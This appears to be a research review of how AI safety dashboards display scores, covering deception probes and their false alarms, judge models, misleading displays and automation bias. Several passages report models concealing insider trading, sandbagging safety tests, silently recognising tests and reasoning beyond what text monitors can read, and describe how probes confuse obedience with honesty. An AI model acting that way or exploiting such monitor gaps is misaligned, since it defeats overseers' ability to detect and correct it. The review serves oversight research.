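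The model's internal activity at each token is a list of several thousand numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the values are high under the deceptive instruction and low under the honest one. Researchers leave out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe can't simply learn whether the finished statement is true. The score for a new reply is the average of the values across its tokens.

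The score estimates which of two instructions the model received. Calling it "deception risk" assumes that a model told to play a deceptive person has something in common with a model that misleads a user for its own reasons. It also assumes that the probe detects this common element and not some other difference between the two instructions.

Some evidence supports this assumption. According to Natarajan and colleagues, earlier researchers found that such a probe could detect a model concealing insider trading, or deliberately doing badly on a safety test, with an AUROC above 0.96. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive reply above a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. This is a good result because the probe was trained only on simple facts. But the same researchers noticed that it sometimes gave high scores to completely honest replies.

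### Sarcasm, recitals and role-play

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026, *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*) tested two of these earlier probes on replies that contain falsehoods but deceive nobody. In one set, the user had asked for sarcasm, and in another, the user had proposed a game of "wrong answers only". In a third, the model played an actor rehearsing a scene in which a student gives a false excuse about a grandmother's surgery. The probes classified between 87% and 100% of these replies as deceptive.

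The results on other material were more mixed. When the model translated or paraphrased someone else's lie, or spoke as an alien visitor to Earth, the probes wrongly flagged fewer than 36% of replies. When it spoke as a medieval peasant, one probe flagged 96% and the other 4%. The two probes were trained on different data, and someone who saw only the label "deception" could not tell which one was in use. Gupta and colleagues say their results may not hold for other probes or models.

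In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, with 8,916 replies from three models. The models answered factual questions, such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, once as a helpful assistant and once in the role of someone who rejects the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. But here a good probe was supposed to flag the role-played falsehoods, because the researchers define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says in its normal role as an assistant. They reason that a false answer can harm a user whatever produced it.

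The two studies therefore define a correct score differently. If a model playing a medieval physician says that bad air causes disease, a high score is a false alarm under the first study's definition and a success under the second's. The first definition would suit a company that wants to catch models with hidden aims, and the second would suit one that wants to protect users from falsehoods. But an operator can't tell from a tile labelled "deception" which definition applies, and a probe that does well by one may do badly by the other.

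Many earlier probes did badly even by the definition that counts role-play as lying. Most had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on an initial test, but every true answer in that test came with the instruction to be a helpful assistant and every false one with the instruction to play a role, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues then placed the true and false answers under the same role-play instruction. They also built a test of obedience, in which the model was told to answer sums such as 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke this rule, and the false answer, "[11]", followed it. These are some of their results for Llama 3.3 70B.

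| What the probe learned from | Separate instructions | Same role-play instruction | Obedience test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Paired truthful and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The new probe from von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

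A result far below 0.5 is worse than guessing. In the obedience test, it means the probes rated the obedient wrong answer as more truthful than the disobedient right one. They had apparently learned to detect whether the model was following instructions, which usually goes along with telling the truth. All the earlier probes failed at least one test of this kind. The only one that did well on the obedience test gave reversed results on other tests.

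This is a serious flaw for a company that monitors its assistant. If a user or an attacker tells the assistant to lie and it obeys, a probe that tracks obedience could give the lie a reassuring score.

The results in the last row of the table are more encouraging. The new probe is as simple as the others, but its training data include questions that the model has been told to answer wrongly, so obeying no longer always means answering truthfully. Its AUROC stayed at 0.900 or above on the role-play tests with all three models. It also passed the obedience test, which is less surprising because von Klinski and colleagues chose its training data to remove that very confusion. They expect that other confusions remain. With a newer model, Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" passed all their tests for specific confusions but still scored 0.171 on role-play, which nobody has explained. All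 the replies were short answers to single questions, whereas companies most want to monitor agents on long tasks.

### One label for many kinds of deception

Another possible reason for these uneven results, according to Natarajan and colleagues, is that deception is too varied for one probe to detect. They trained 2,000 probes on a small model, Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the part of the network each probe read and the tokens it used. The wording of the instructions accounted for 71% of the differences in performance, and the choice of facts for only 2.5%.

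Natarajan and colleagues wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment, exaggeration and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single replacement reached 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers chose after seeing the results, which a company with live traffic can't do.

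To check how much of this gain might remain in practice, they generated new test conversations for each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases but was among the three best in only 8. These results moderately support their advice that a company should decide which kind of deception worries it and choose a probe for that kind.

The standard probe did worst on a dataset that pressures models to lie about known facts. Its AUROC was 0.374, so it tended to score honest replies as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe trained on instructions about outright lies correctly classified it as honest. Natarajan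 and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may classify honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

They conclude from the importance of the instructions that these probes detect an intent to deceive. The obedience test suggests instead that the probes detect how a reply relates to the instructions the model was given. Changing the instructions would affect the probes under either explanation, so the 71% figure can't show which one is right.

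The strongest evidence that probes could work comes from a side experiment by Natarajan and colleagues. They trained a probe on part of each deception dataset and tested it on the rest, and the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The model's internal activity therefore differs between honest and deceptive replies of the same kind. Some of that difference may come from quirks of each dataset, but the main difficulty seems to be finding training examples that resemble the deception a company will face.

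### Turning internal activity into words

Companies have a growing reason to want such tools. Many monitors, including OpenAI's, read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If these trends continue, monitors that read only text will miss more of the models' reasoning.

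Anthropic's interpretability team has been developing tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This is a developer's assessment of its own tools.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to translate a language model's internal activity into text. One language model writes a description of a piece of that activity, and a second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. It does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or understandable to people, although they did become more informative as training went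 on.

Anthropic used this method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, and found signs that the model had recognised some situations as tests without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with independent methods, which provided the convergent evidence that a deception score needs. An operator reading a translated sentence on a dashboard usually won't have time for such checks. The sentence also has no error bar, and its fluent wording may make a doubtful reading of the model's activity look more certain than a number would.

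### TalkTuner, a probe that users could see

Published studies have displayed scores from hardly any of these probes. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is an exception. It describes TalkTuner, a dashboard built for a chatbot based on Llama 2. The model is long out of date and the people watching the dashboard were users, not operators, but the study covers the whole process from training the probes to displaying their scores.

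The dashboard showed the chatbot's "user model", its internal picture of the person it was talking to. It listed the user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a percentage for confidence. Chen and colleagues had no real conversations labeled with this information, so they had language models invent thousands, telling them, for example, that the user was male. To read gender, for example, the software added the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is" to the conversation, and a probe classified the model's internal activity at the end of that sentence. On invented conversations held back from training, the probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

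Then 19 people used the chatbot to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, including the early ones when it had little information, it was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. Nobody had checked the fourth score it displayed, socioeconomic status, against real people, because Chen and colleagues didn't ask participants about it.

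Even 78% is lower than the score of a screen that permanently showed "adult", "college and beyond" and "male", which would have been right about 81% of the time. All 19 participants were adults with at least a college degree. Only two were over 35, so at most two could have counted as "older adults", a category for people over 64. The study therefore can't show that the age and education scores distinguish between people of different ages and education levels, which is the minimum their labels imply.

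But accuracy about the user may not be the right test, because the scores could describe either who the user is or who the chatbot treats them as. One male participant saw that the dashboard classified him as female while the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. The score was wrong about his gender but correctly explained the chatbot's behaviour. Chen and colleagues observed several such cases.

The second construct needs different evidence. Chen and colleagues altered the chatbot's internal activity in a direction learned by a probe and checked whether the chatbot's answers changed to match. When they used the probes that supplied the displayed scores, GPT-4 correctly matched two answers to their settings for 80% to 93% of the test questions. When they used a second set of probes, which the dashboard used to let people change the settings, GPT-4 did so for 93% to 100%. After the socioeconomic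 status setting was changed to low, the chatbot claimed there were no direct flights to Hawaii, though it had offered some before.

There is reasonable evidence that these scores reflect something that influences the chatbot, but much weaker evidence that they describe the user. A specialist would take the term "user model" to mean the former, but somebody who sees the word "female" beside a percentage would naturally think the computer is guessing their gender. Ten participants said that their trust in the chatbot depended on whether the dashboard described them correctly, which suggests that they judged it as a description of themselves.

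The same ambiguity affects deception scores. A high score could mean that the reply misleads somebody or that the model is in a state associated with lying. An operator who finds that a flagged reply is true has ruled out only the first meaning.

### Judge models

Judge models, like the ones that grade commands in Watcher, are easier to check because people can read the same transcript and instructions. They do well on some tasks. Hu asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to relabel 150 test items according to each benchmark's written policy, without showing them the existing labels. The judges' agreement with the existing labels was 0.89 and 0.87, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This high agreement suggests that a modern judge with a clear definition can apply it much as the makers of a benchmark would.

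Scores for vaguer constructs are less stable. Gupta and colleagues looked at studies in which a judge rates a model's answers from 0 ("totally misaligned" with human values) to 100, and researchers count low-scoring answers as misaligned. They rescored one set of answers with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Counting scores of 30 or below as misaligned put 42.0% of the answers in that group, while counting only scores below 30 put 26.9% there. About 15% of the answers must have scored exactly 30.

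The choice of judge also affected the score. On another set of answers, Gupta and colleagues found a misalignment rate of 3.7% with GPT-4o mini as the judge and 8.0% with GPT-5 mini, using the same cut-off. A vendor's routine upgrade of the judge could therefore double the misalignment rate shown on a dashboard, even if the monitored system had not changed.

Averaging partly solves the problem with the cut-off. A judge that outputs "30" has usually given some probability to 20 and 40 as well, and software can average over all of these scores. With averaging, the rate in the first example was 32.7% whether or not 30 counted. But averaging doesn't make different judges agree, and it requires access to the judge's probabilities, which some companies don't provide. Gupta and colleagues recommend using such rates only for comparison, not as guarantees of safety.

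A judge can also agree closely with human raters when the scenarios it scores are flawed. For DeceptionBench, a test of deceptive behaviour, the reported agreement between the judge and human raters was 97.1%. Gupta and colleagues found that in 27 of its 150 scenarios, at least one version of the prompt left out a fact that the model needed to know it was being asked to deceive. In one scenario, the model has to present the tax authority with a certificate for a charitable donation. The judge is told that nobody made the donation, but the prompt doesn't mention this, so a model that presents the certificate in good faith can receive the same verdict as one that knowingly helps with fraud.

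### What vendors say their scores mean

There is much less evidence about commercial products. Liu and colleagues left commercial moderation services out of their calibration study because those services' scores can't simply be interpreted as probabilities. If a customer's dashboard shows a score of 0.82 from such a service as "82% likely to be harmful", it adds an interpretation that may be wrong.

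Customers may also be unable to check a model's calibration. Hu couldn't measure it in the usual way for GPT-5.4 mini because OpenAI's interface doesn't provide the probabilities behind that model's answers. One alternative is to ask a model to rate its confidence from 1 to 10. In Hu's tests, these ratings were better calibrated than the underlying probabilities for all six general-purpose models, although they were worse at identifying the verdicts most likely to be wrong. It may therefore be better to display the ratings but use the underlying probabilities to decide which cases a person should review.

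Even a well-documented score can be easy to misread on the screen. Watcher's session grades partly reflect possible damage, so a label such as "High" could mean either a probable small problem or an unlikely disaster. The meaning of its "deception" category depends heavily on how deception is defined, as the studies above show. Its 93% detection rate, like TalkTuner's 94% to 98%, comes from synthetic data, and TalkTuner's probes did noticeably worse when real people used it.

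## What changes when a score becomes a colour, a gauge or a grade?

When a score of 0.51 turns a tile red, the colour suggests to the operator that this case differs in kind from the green one beside it and needs action, neither of which follows from the number alone. A gauge adds a scale with a good end and a bad end, and a letter grade adds a judgement familiar from school. These additions can mislead even if the score is valid. Some of the problems are arithmetic, so they can affect any dashboard. The evidence on how people read displays comes mostly from weather forecasting, public transport, data science and one nuclear accident, plus three small studies of AI dashboards.

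### Colours near a threshold

Suppose a tile turns red when a harm score reaches 0.50, and the score varies each time the software computes it. If the scores for a case follow a bell curve with an average of 0.49 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the tile will show red about 42% of the time.

| True score | Share of readings that show red |
|---:|---:|
| 0.40 | 2% |
| 0.45 | 16% |
| 0.49 | 42% |
| 0.51 | 58% |
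| 0.55 | 84% |
| 0.60 | 98% |

If the software scores the 0.49 case twice, the two tiles have different colours 49% of the time. If it scores the case ten times and the tile stays red after any red reading, the tile almost certainly ends up red. Even a case at 0.40 has a 21% chance of ending up red when scored ten times under this rule.

Averaging helps, but the software would have to average about 68 independent readings to bring the 0.49 case down to a 5% chance of showing red. An amber band does slightly better with a single reading. If amber covers scores from 0.42 to 0.58, the case shows red about 4% of the time and amber most of the time, which is a fair description of a borderline case. Cases near the edges of the band still change colour, but to or from amber and not straight from green to red. Neither method determines where the threshold should be, which depends on the consequences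 of each kind of mistake.

Letter grades have more thresholds. The dashboard in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* converts scores out of 100 into fifteen grades, from F− to A+. Anthropic's models scored 73.3 for cyber offence, a B, and 73.4 on one test in that category, a B+. The dashboard prints the number beside the letter, so a careful reader can see that the difference is tiny.

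An exact number has the opposite problem, because it suggests more precision than the score has. If two messages score 82 and 78 and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 5 points, there is about a 29% chance that the second message has the higher true score, assuming we know nothing else about them. More decimal places make the false precision worse. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that the bank BNP Paribas built for staff who review language models before approving them. Three of the four models tested have a capability score of 0.800, which looks precise but means only that each model passed four of five tests.

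### One number for many things

Suppose a dashboard scores an assistant in ten safety categories, where 1 is best, and shows green if the average is at least 0.90. Nine categories score 0.99 and one scores 0.40. The average is 0.931, so the tile is green. It would stay green even if the weak category fell to 0.09. With twenty categories, one could score zero and the tile would still be green if the rest scored 0.99, so a company that adds easy tests to its dashboard makes a serious failure harder to see.

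Similarly, the systemic-risk dashboard gives Google's models a B− (60.9) for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. That is the average of an A+ (97.2) on direct requests for help with chemical or biological harm and a D− (24.6) on requests specific enough to be operationally useful. The two scores suggest that the models refuse obvious requests but often answer detailed ones, which is a more worrying and more useful finding than the B−. Readers can see both scores by expanding the row.

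The dashboard also lets readers switch from average to worst-case scores. The worst-case view takes the model's lowest score on each test question, across several rewordings and a simulated work setting, and then averages over the questions. The 18 models tested scored 14 to 37 points lower in this view. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B had nearly equal average scores, 72.35 and 72.42, but their worst-case scores were 50.28 and 35.83. Anyone choosing between them by average score would have missed that Llama's safety depends much more on how the user phrases a request.

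A company could avoid averages by colouring the tile according to its lowest category, but this makes noise a bigger problem. If all ten categories have a true score of 0.95 and the noise is 0.05 as before, at least one reading falls below 0.90 about 82% of the time. An operator would soon learn to ignore that tile. Showing the average with the name and score of the weakest category avoids both problems but takes up more space on the screen.

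VERA's main gauge, the "Trust Factor", is a weighted average of four scores, each from 0 to 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, it works out as follows.

| Component | Weight | Score | Points on the gauge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cyber resilience | 35% | 0.375 | 13.13 |
| Toxicity | 25% | 0.750 | 18.75 |
| Privacy | 20% | 0.728 | 14.56 |
| Robustness | 20% | 1.000 | 20.00 |
| Total | 100% | | 66.44 |

The gauge shows 66.4, in the orange band that runs from 40 to 70. The cyber resilience score alone would fall in the band below. Quériaux and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer who reads only the gauge would not see this.

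Two of the four components don't distinguish between the models. The privacy score comes from scanning a set of invented bank documents, so it is 0.728 for every model. Every model also got 1.000 for robustness, which was measured with a simpler substitute check because the software that ran the models didn't supply the probabilities that the proper test needs. Any model in the test would therefore have received more than half of Llama's 66.4 points. Without the substitute check, and with the other weights scaled up to compensate, the gauge would show 58.0. The Trust Factor looks like a verdict when it is shown as a large coloured dial at the top of a page, although the bank's team regards it only as an aid to navigation.

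### Why a risk matrix can rank risks backwards

Many organisations sort risks with a matrix, a coloured grid with probability on one side and severity on the other. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that such a grid can give the smaller of two risks the more urgent colour.

In the simplest colour-coded risk grid, probability and severity each run from 0 to 1 and are divided at 0.5. A hazard is green if both values are low, red if both are high, and yellow otherwise. The size of a risk is its probability times its severity, which is the average loss to expect.

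| | Probability | Severity | Colour | Expected loss |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Hazard A | 0.60 | 0.15 | Yellow | 0.09 |
| Hazard B | 0.40 | 0.35 | Green | 0.14 |

An operator who follows the colours deals with hazard A first, although hazard B is more than 50% larger. This happens because hazards with the same expected loss lie along a curve (0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.3 × 0.3), but the grid's cells are rectangles, so no colouring of the cells can follow the curve. A finer grid makes the errors smaller but doesn't remove them.

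Cox showed that a risk matrix can be worse than useless for hazards whose probability and severity add up to 0.75. Among these hazards, every green one has a higher expected loss than every yellow one, so a manager who picked hazards at random would do better than one who trusted the colours. Matrices do much better when likely hazards also tend to be severe. AI agents' mistakes probably follow the opposite pattern more often, since many are small and few are disastrous.

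Cox also calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than 10%. These results don't measure how people use matrices. A team that uses one to start a discussion may still benefit from it, and Cox found little research either way on whether matrices improve decisions. But software that already has a probability and an estimate of the damage can avoid the problem by multiplying them.

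### Missing data that looks like a result

*Surfacing Visualization Mirages* (McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll, 2020) uses "mirage" for a chart that seems to support a conclusion until someone looks more closely at the chart or its data. One example plots energy use by country from 2000 to 2012. Energy use seems to collapse in 2012 if the software adds up the countries, and to soar if it averages them. This happens because far fewer countries had data for 2012, and those that did were members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that use more energy than others. Neither chart shows that data are missing.

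The same thing could happen to a chart of safety alerts. Suppose a company runs an assistant in ten regions, nine with 10 alerts a day and one with 60. The total is 150 and the average is 15. If logging fails in seven of the quieter regions, the total falls to 80 and the average across the regions still reporting rises to about 27. A manager looking at the total would see a big improvement while one looking at the average would see a crisis, although the assistant's behaviour hasn't changed.

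McNutt and colleagues also show four sets of invented sales figures that produce the same bar chart, in which product Y outsells product X. In one set the difference comes from a single extreme value, in another from a value that someone may have entered repeatedly, and in a third from having too few records. They suggest redrawing such a chart 100 times from random resamples of its records and counting how often the same bar is taller. A company could use this check on a chart comparing two AI models without knowing the right answer, but it can't detect missing records.

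A dashboard has to show something when a score is missing, and the most convenient choices are often reassuring. If a guard model times out and the software records a zero, the tile turns green. VERA's substitute robustness check caused a subtler problem in one internal review, where a reviewer mistook a substitute score for a real measurement because the two looked identical. VERA now marks substitute scores in its results table, but the gauge still includes them without a mark.

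Expertise only partly protects people from misreading charts. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists use two popular tools that chart how a machine-learning model reaches its predictions. The researchers had planted problems in the data, such as replacing missing ages with the average age. They then surveyed 197 more data scientists. Many trusted the charts too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Operators usually have less training and less time to study a display than these data scientists, who build models for a living.

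### The valve light at Three Mile Island

The best-known case of a misleading indicator is from the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. This account follows *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and within seconds a relief valve opened, as designed, to reduce it. The reactor then shut itself down, but its fuel kept producing heat and still needed cooling. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close, so the control system cut the electric power holding it open, and a light on the control panel went out.

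The valve had stuck open. The light went out when power to the valve was cut, whether or not the valve had closed. The operators took the unlit light to mean that it had. For more than two hours, cooling water escaped through a valve they believed was shut.

The plant's owners had added the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. But the light showed only the command sent to the valve, so the operators had to assume that the valve had moved as commanded.

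A second display made things worse. The operators had learned to judge the amount of water in the system by the level in one tank, the pressuriser. Water was leaving through the valve, but steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing that level up. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were forcing water in. The operators feared that the system would fill completely, which their training had taught them to avoid, so they cut the flow. No instrument directly measured how much water covered the reactor's core.

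The operators did have evidence that the valve was open. Hot water was flowing through the pipe behind it. One emergency procedure gave a pipe temperature of 200°F as a sign of an open valve, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. But the pipe had run hot for some time because of a small leak, so the crew discounted the reading. Gauges for the tank that collected the escaping water were on a panel out of the operators' sight, and more than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes.

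Someone closed a backup valve after 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant, over a third of the system's capacity, had escaped. The top of the core was uncovered and the fuel was badly damaged; later inspections showed about half of it had melted. The Commission concluded that the accident would have been a minor event if the stuck valve had closed, if the operators had realised it was open, or if they had left the emergency pumps running.

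One accident can't show how often such indicators mislead people, and the light was only one of several causes, along with poor training and procedures. But the same design error is easy to make in software. A tile labelled "Agent stopped" may change when the dashboard sends the stop command, even if a process the agent started is still running on another machine. "Monitoring on" may mean only that somebody switched it on in the settings, even if no scores are arriving. The remedy is to measure the result or to label the tile with what it does measure, such as "Stop command sent".

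### Showing how uncertain a score is

A dashboard could show how uncertain its scores are so that users can take this into account. Experiments on everyday forecasts suggest that showing uncertainty can help people a good deal, although designers often worry that it will confuse them.

*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) reports three experiments in which participants played the manager of a road maintenance company. Each night they decided whether to pay for salting the roads or risk a larger penalty if the roads froze. Everyone saw a forecast of the lowest temperature. Some also saw how uncertain it was, and others received advice on whether to salt, much like a conventional weather warning. Compared with people who saw only the temperature, those who saw the uncertainty salted more often when they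 should have, salted less often when they didn't need to, and trusted the forecasts more. When the researchers made the forecasts less accurate, people who saw only temperatures became reluctant to act, and this effect was weaker among those who saw the uncertainty.

The form of the display also affects how well people decide. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (2018), Fernandes, Walls and colleagues had people decide when to leave for a bus and paid them according to how well they chose. One display showed 50 dots spread along a timeline, each representing a 2% chance that the bus would arrive at that time. A person willing to miss one bus in ten could count five dots from the left and arrive by then. People with this display earned 97% of what a perfect decision-maker would have earned, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only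 a single predicted time, and their choices were more consistent. People who were given the uncertainty as text did less well, and their results depended on which probability the text gave.

People can fail to realise that a picture shows uncertainty at all. Joslyn and Savelli (2021) call this the deterministic construal error in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*. In their earlier research, a bracket around a forecast temperature marked the range in which the temperature would probably fall. About a third of people thought the ends of the bracket were the day's high and the night's low, even though a key explained it. Giving the range as text didn't cause the same confusion. Joslyn and Savelli point out that most experiments can't detect this error, because the researchers tell participants in advance that the display shows uncertainty. An operator may have had no such explanation,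 and could easily mistake a shaded band around a risk score for the range of scores over the past hour.

A display can also show the wrong kind of uncertainty. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects in Scientific Results* (2020), Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman asked people how much they would pay for a better boulder in an imaginary sliding contest. Some saw error bars for each boulder's average distance, which are narrow because an average over many slides is precise. Others saw error bars for single slides, which are wide because slides vary a lot. Both charts were correct and followed scientific custom, but people who saw the narrow bars overestimated how much the better boulder would help and offered to pay more.

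This mistake is easy to make with dashboards that summarise heavy traffic. Suppose 10,000 messages have an average deception score of 12, with a standard deviation of 25. The usual error bar for the average runs from about 11.5 to 12.5. That narrow range would look reassuring, but individual messages might score anywhere from 0 to 100, and the operator has to deal with individual messages.

The weather and bus experiments apply only partly to AI dashboards. Forecasters can compare their probabilities with what happened the next day, so they have a trustworthy estimate of uncertainty to show. The makers of a deception score usually don't have one. They could display "82 ± 5" to show how much the score varies between runs, but that range leaves out most of the doubt, which is about whether the score reflects deception or role-play. Seeing the range might well make an operator trust the score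 more. If the larger doubt hasn't been quantified, a plain sentence such as "often high for fiction" would be less misleading than an error bar.

### What tests of AI dashboards have measured

The 21 people who tried the systemic-risk dashboard were less sure of its limits than of what its score represents. Only 10 agreed in the questionnaire that they understood what the score does not represent. Twelve said they could tell missing measurements from poor performance, and 13 said they could read the grades without relying on colour.

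The questionnaire didn't ask about the dashboard's grade for "loss of control". The dashboard defines this as humans losing the ability to direct, correct or shut down a model, but it bases the grade on a single test of forced-choice questions about, for instance, whether the model wants power or would side with other AI systems. A model could answer those questions perfectly and still ignore a stop command. The expanded view shows that the grade rests on one test, but not how much that test leaves out.

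*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) tested a dashboard for chatbots that act as therapists. The dashboard displayed the results of 369 simulated therapy sessions, in which another AI system played patients with alcohol problems. Nine people used it: three mental health professionals, two engineers, two people who test AI systems for weaknesses and two policy experts. They gave it an average usability score of 76.67 out of 100, above the usual website average of 68. They also completed tasks such as judging whether a chatbot was safe enough to recommend to a patient, but the published results, which are ratings and interviews, don't show whether anyone judged correctly.

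The interviews are more informative than the ratings. Participants wanted the dashboard to show how the researchers had validated the simulated patients. They also wanted a comparison with human counsellors, because without one they couldn't tell whether a high count of bad outcomes meant that a chatbot was dangerous or that recovery from addiction is hard. Most safety dashboards would not meet this sensible request.

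Several participants trusted the data more once somebody had explained the validation, and one sceptic withdrew every objection. The validation may not have deserved that much trust. In one part, the researchers gave each simulated patient a description of its own condition and had it fill in standard clinical questionnaires. Its answers matched the description, which shows that the simulation is consistent but not that it behaves like a real patient. In the other part, nine people with clinical training or experience rated the simulation's realism at 3.77 out of 5, which is good but not overwhelming. A "clinically validated" badge could therefore raise trust more than the evidence justifies. Steenstra and colleagues support showing the validation itself, which at least lets readers judge it.

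VERA's test is the strongest of the three because it checked whether participants' answers were correct. Participants used the raw files from one evaluation to answer six factual questions about it, then used the dashboard to answer six similar questions. The ten people who finished both parts got 27 of 60 answers right with the files and 42 of 60 with the dashboard, and nobody did worse with the dashboard.

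| Type of question | Correct with raw files | Correct with dashboard |
|---|---:|---:|
| Counting results in each colour band | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Ranking a requirement by weakness | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Finding which tests produced a score | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Reading a score and its interval | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Finding one of the model's answers | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Counting how many tests were run | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

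Most of the gain came from questions whose answers the dashboard had already worked out, such as how many results were in each band. People did worse at counting the tests, because the dashboard groups them under broader requirements. With only ten people, that drop could be due to chance. Still, the summary that made the results easier to read also made it harder for a reviewer to see how many tests were run, and so to notice if there were too few.

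Quériaux and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the study. Everyone used the files first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Participants took a median of 30 seconds per question with the dashboard and 56 with the files, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Nine of the ten participants were AI researchers, but the bank built the dashboard for compliance and risk staff. The tenth gave up on most of the questions and did equally badly with both the files and the dashboard.

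VERA also gives a reason to be cautious about relying on ratings. Participants gave an average of 4.11 out of 5 to a statement that launching an evaluation alone was easy, but only five of the nine who had just tried it had succeeded.

None of these studies measured decisions. Someone can correctly read that a model scored 0.375 for cyber resilience and still approve it to handle customers' passwords, or reject a safe model because the gauge is orange. Fernandes and colleagues found the same gap in research on bus displays, which had tested whether people could read a probability but not whether they caught the bus. They studied decisions instead, and paid people for good choices. A similar test of an AI dashboard would give reviewers several models, some with known faults, and count how many bad ones they approve and how many good ones they reject. Quériaux and colleagues plan to study decisions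 with compliance and risk staff. Untested dashboards may become more common in the meantime. *The Future of Visualization Dashboards in the Age of Generative AI* (Dhanoa, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports concerns from 16 dashboard experts, including that AI makes dashboards easier to create without making them easier to validate.

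## What do operators do when the displayed score is wrong?

An operator who reads a screen correctly can still make a bad decision if the score is wrong. Suppose a "deception" tile turns red because a user asked for a story about a con artist, and the operator suspends the account without opening the transcript. Acting on a false cue is an error of commission. Now suppose a coding agent proposes a destructive command, the monitor gives it a low score, and the operator lets it run because the screen showed no warning. Missing a problem because the display didn't flag it is an error of omission.

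In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied both errors, mostly in simulated cockpits, and called the underlying tendency automation bias. Later experiments have mainly involved students, online volunteers and clinicians reading fictional cases. A few recent studies have observed people supervising AI agents, which is much closer to an operator's work.

### Students in a flight simulator

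Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both kinds of error. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred on a screen. They also watched a map and several gauges, and pressed a button whenever the plane passed a marker or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew the aid could be wrong and the map and gauges were always right.

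Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a glance at the map or gauges would have revealed the mistake. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

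Even so, the aid improved the students' overall results. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. At those rates, the aid would do more harm than good only if it failed on more than about a fifth of events. This estimate assumes that students would follow a worse aid just as readily and that all mistakes are equally serious. On a safety dashboard, one missed event could easily do more harm than many correct responses prevent.

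On average, the students thought the aid was about 82% reliable when it was 94%, yet they followed it too often. Asking operators whether they trust a score may therefore reveal little about what they will do when it is wrong. Students who said the aid let them hand over responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds.

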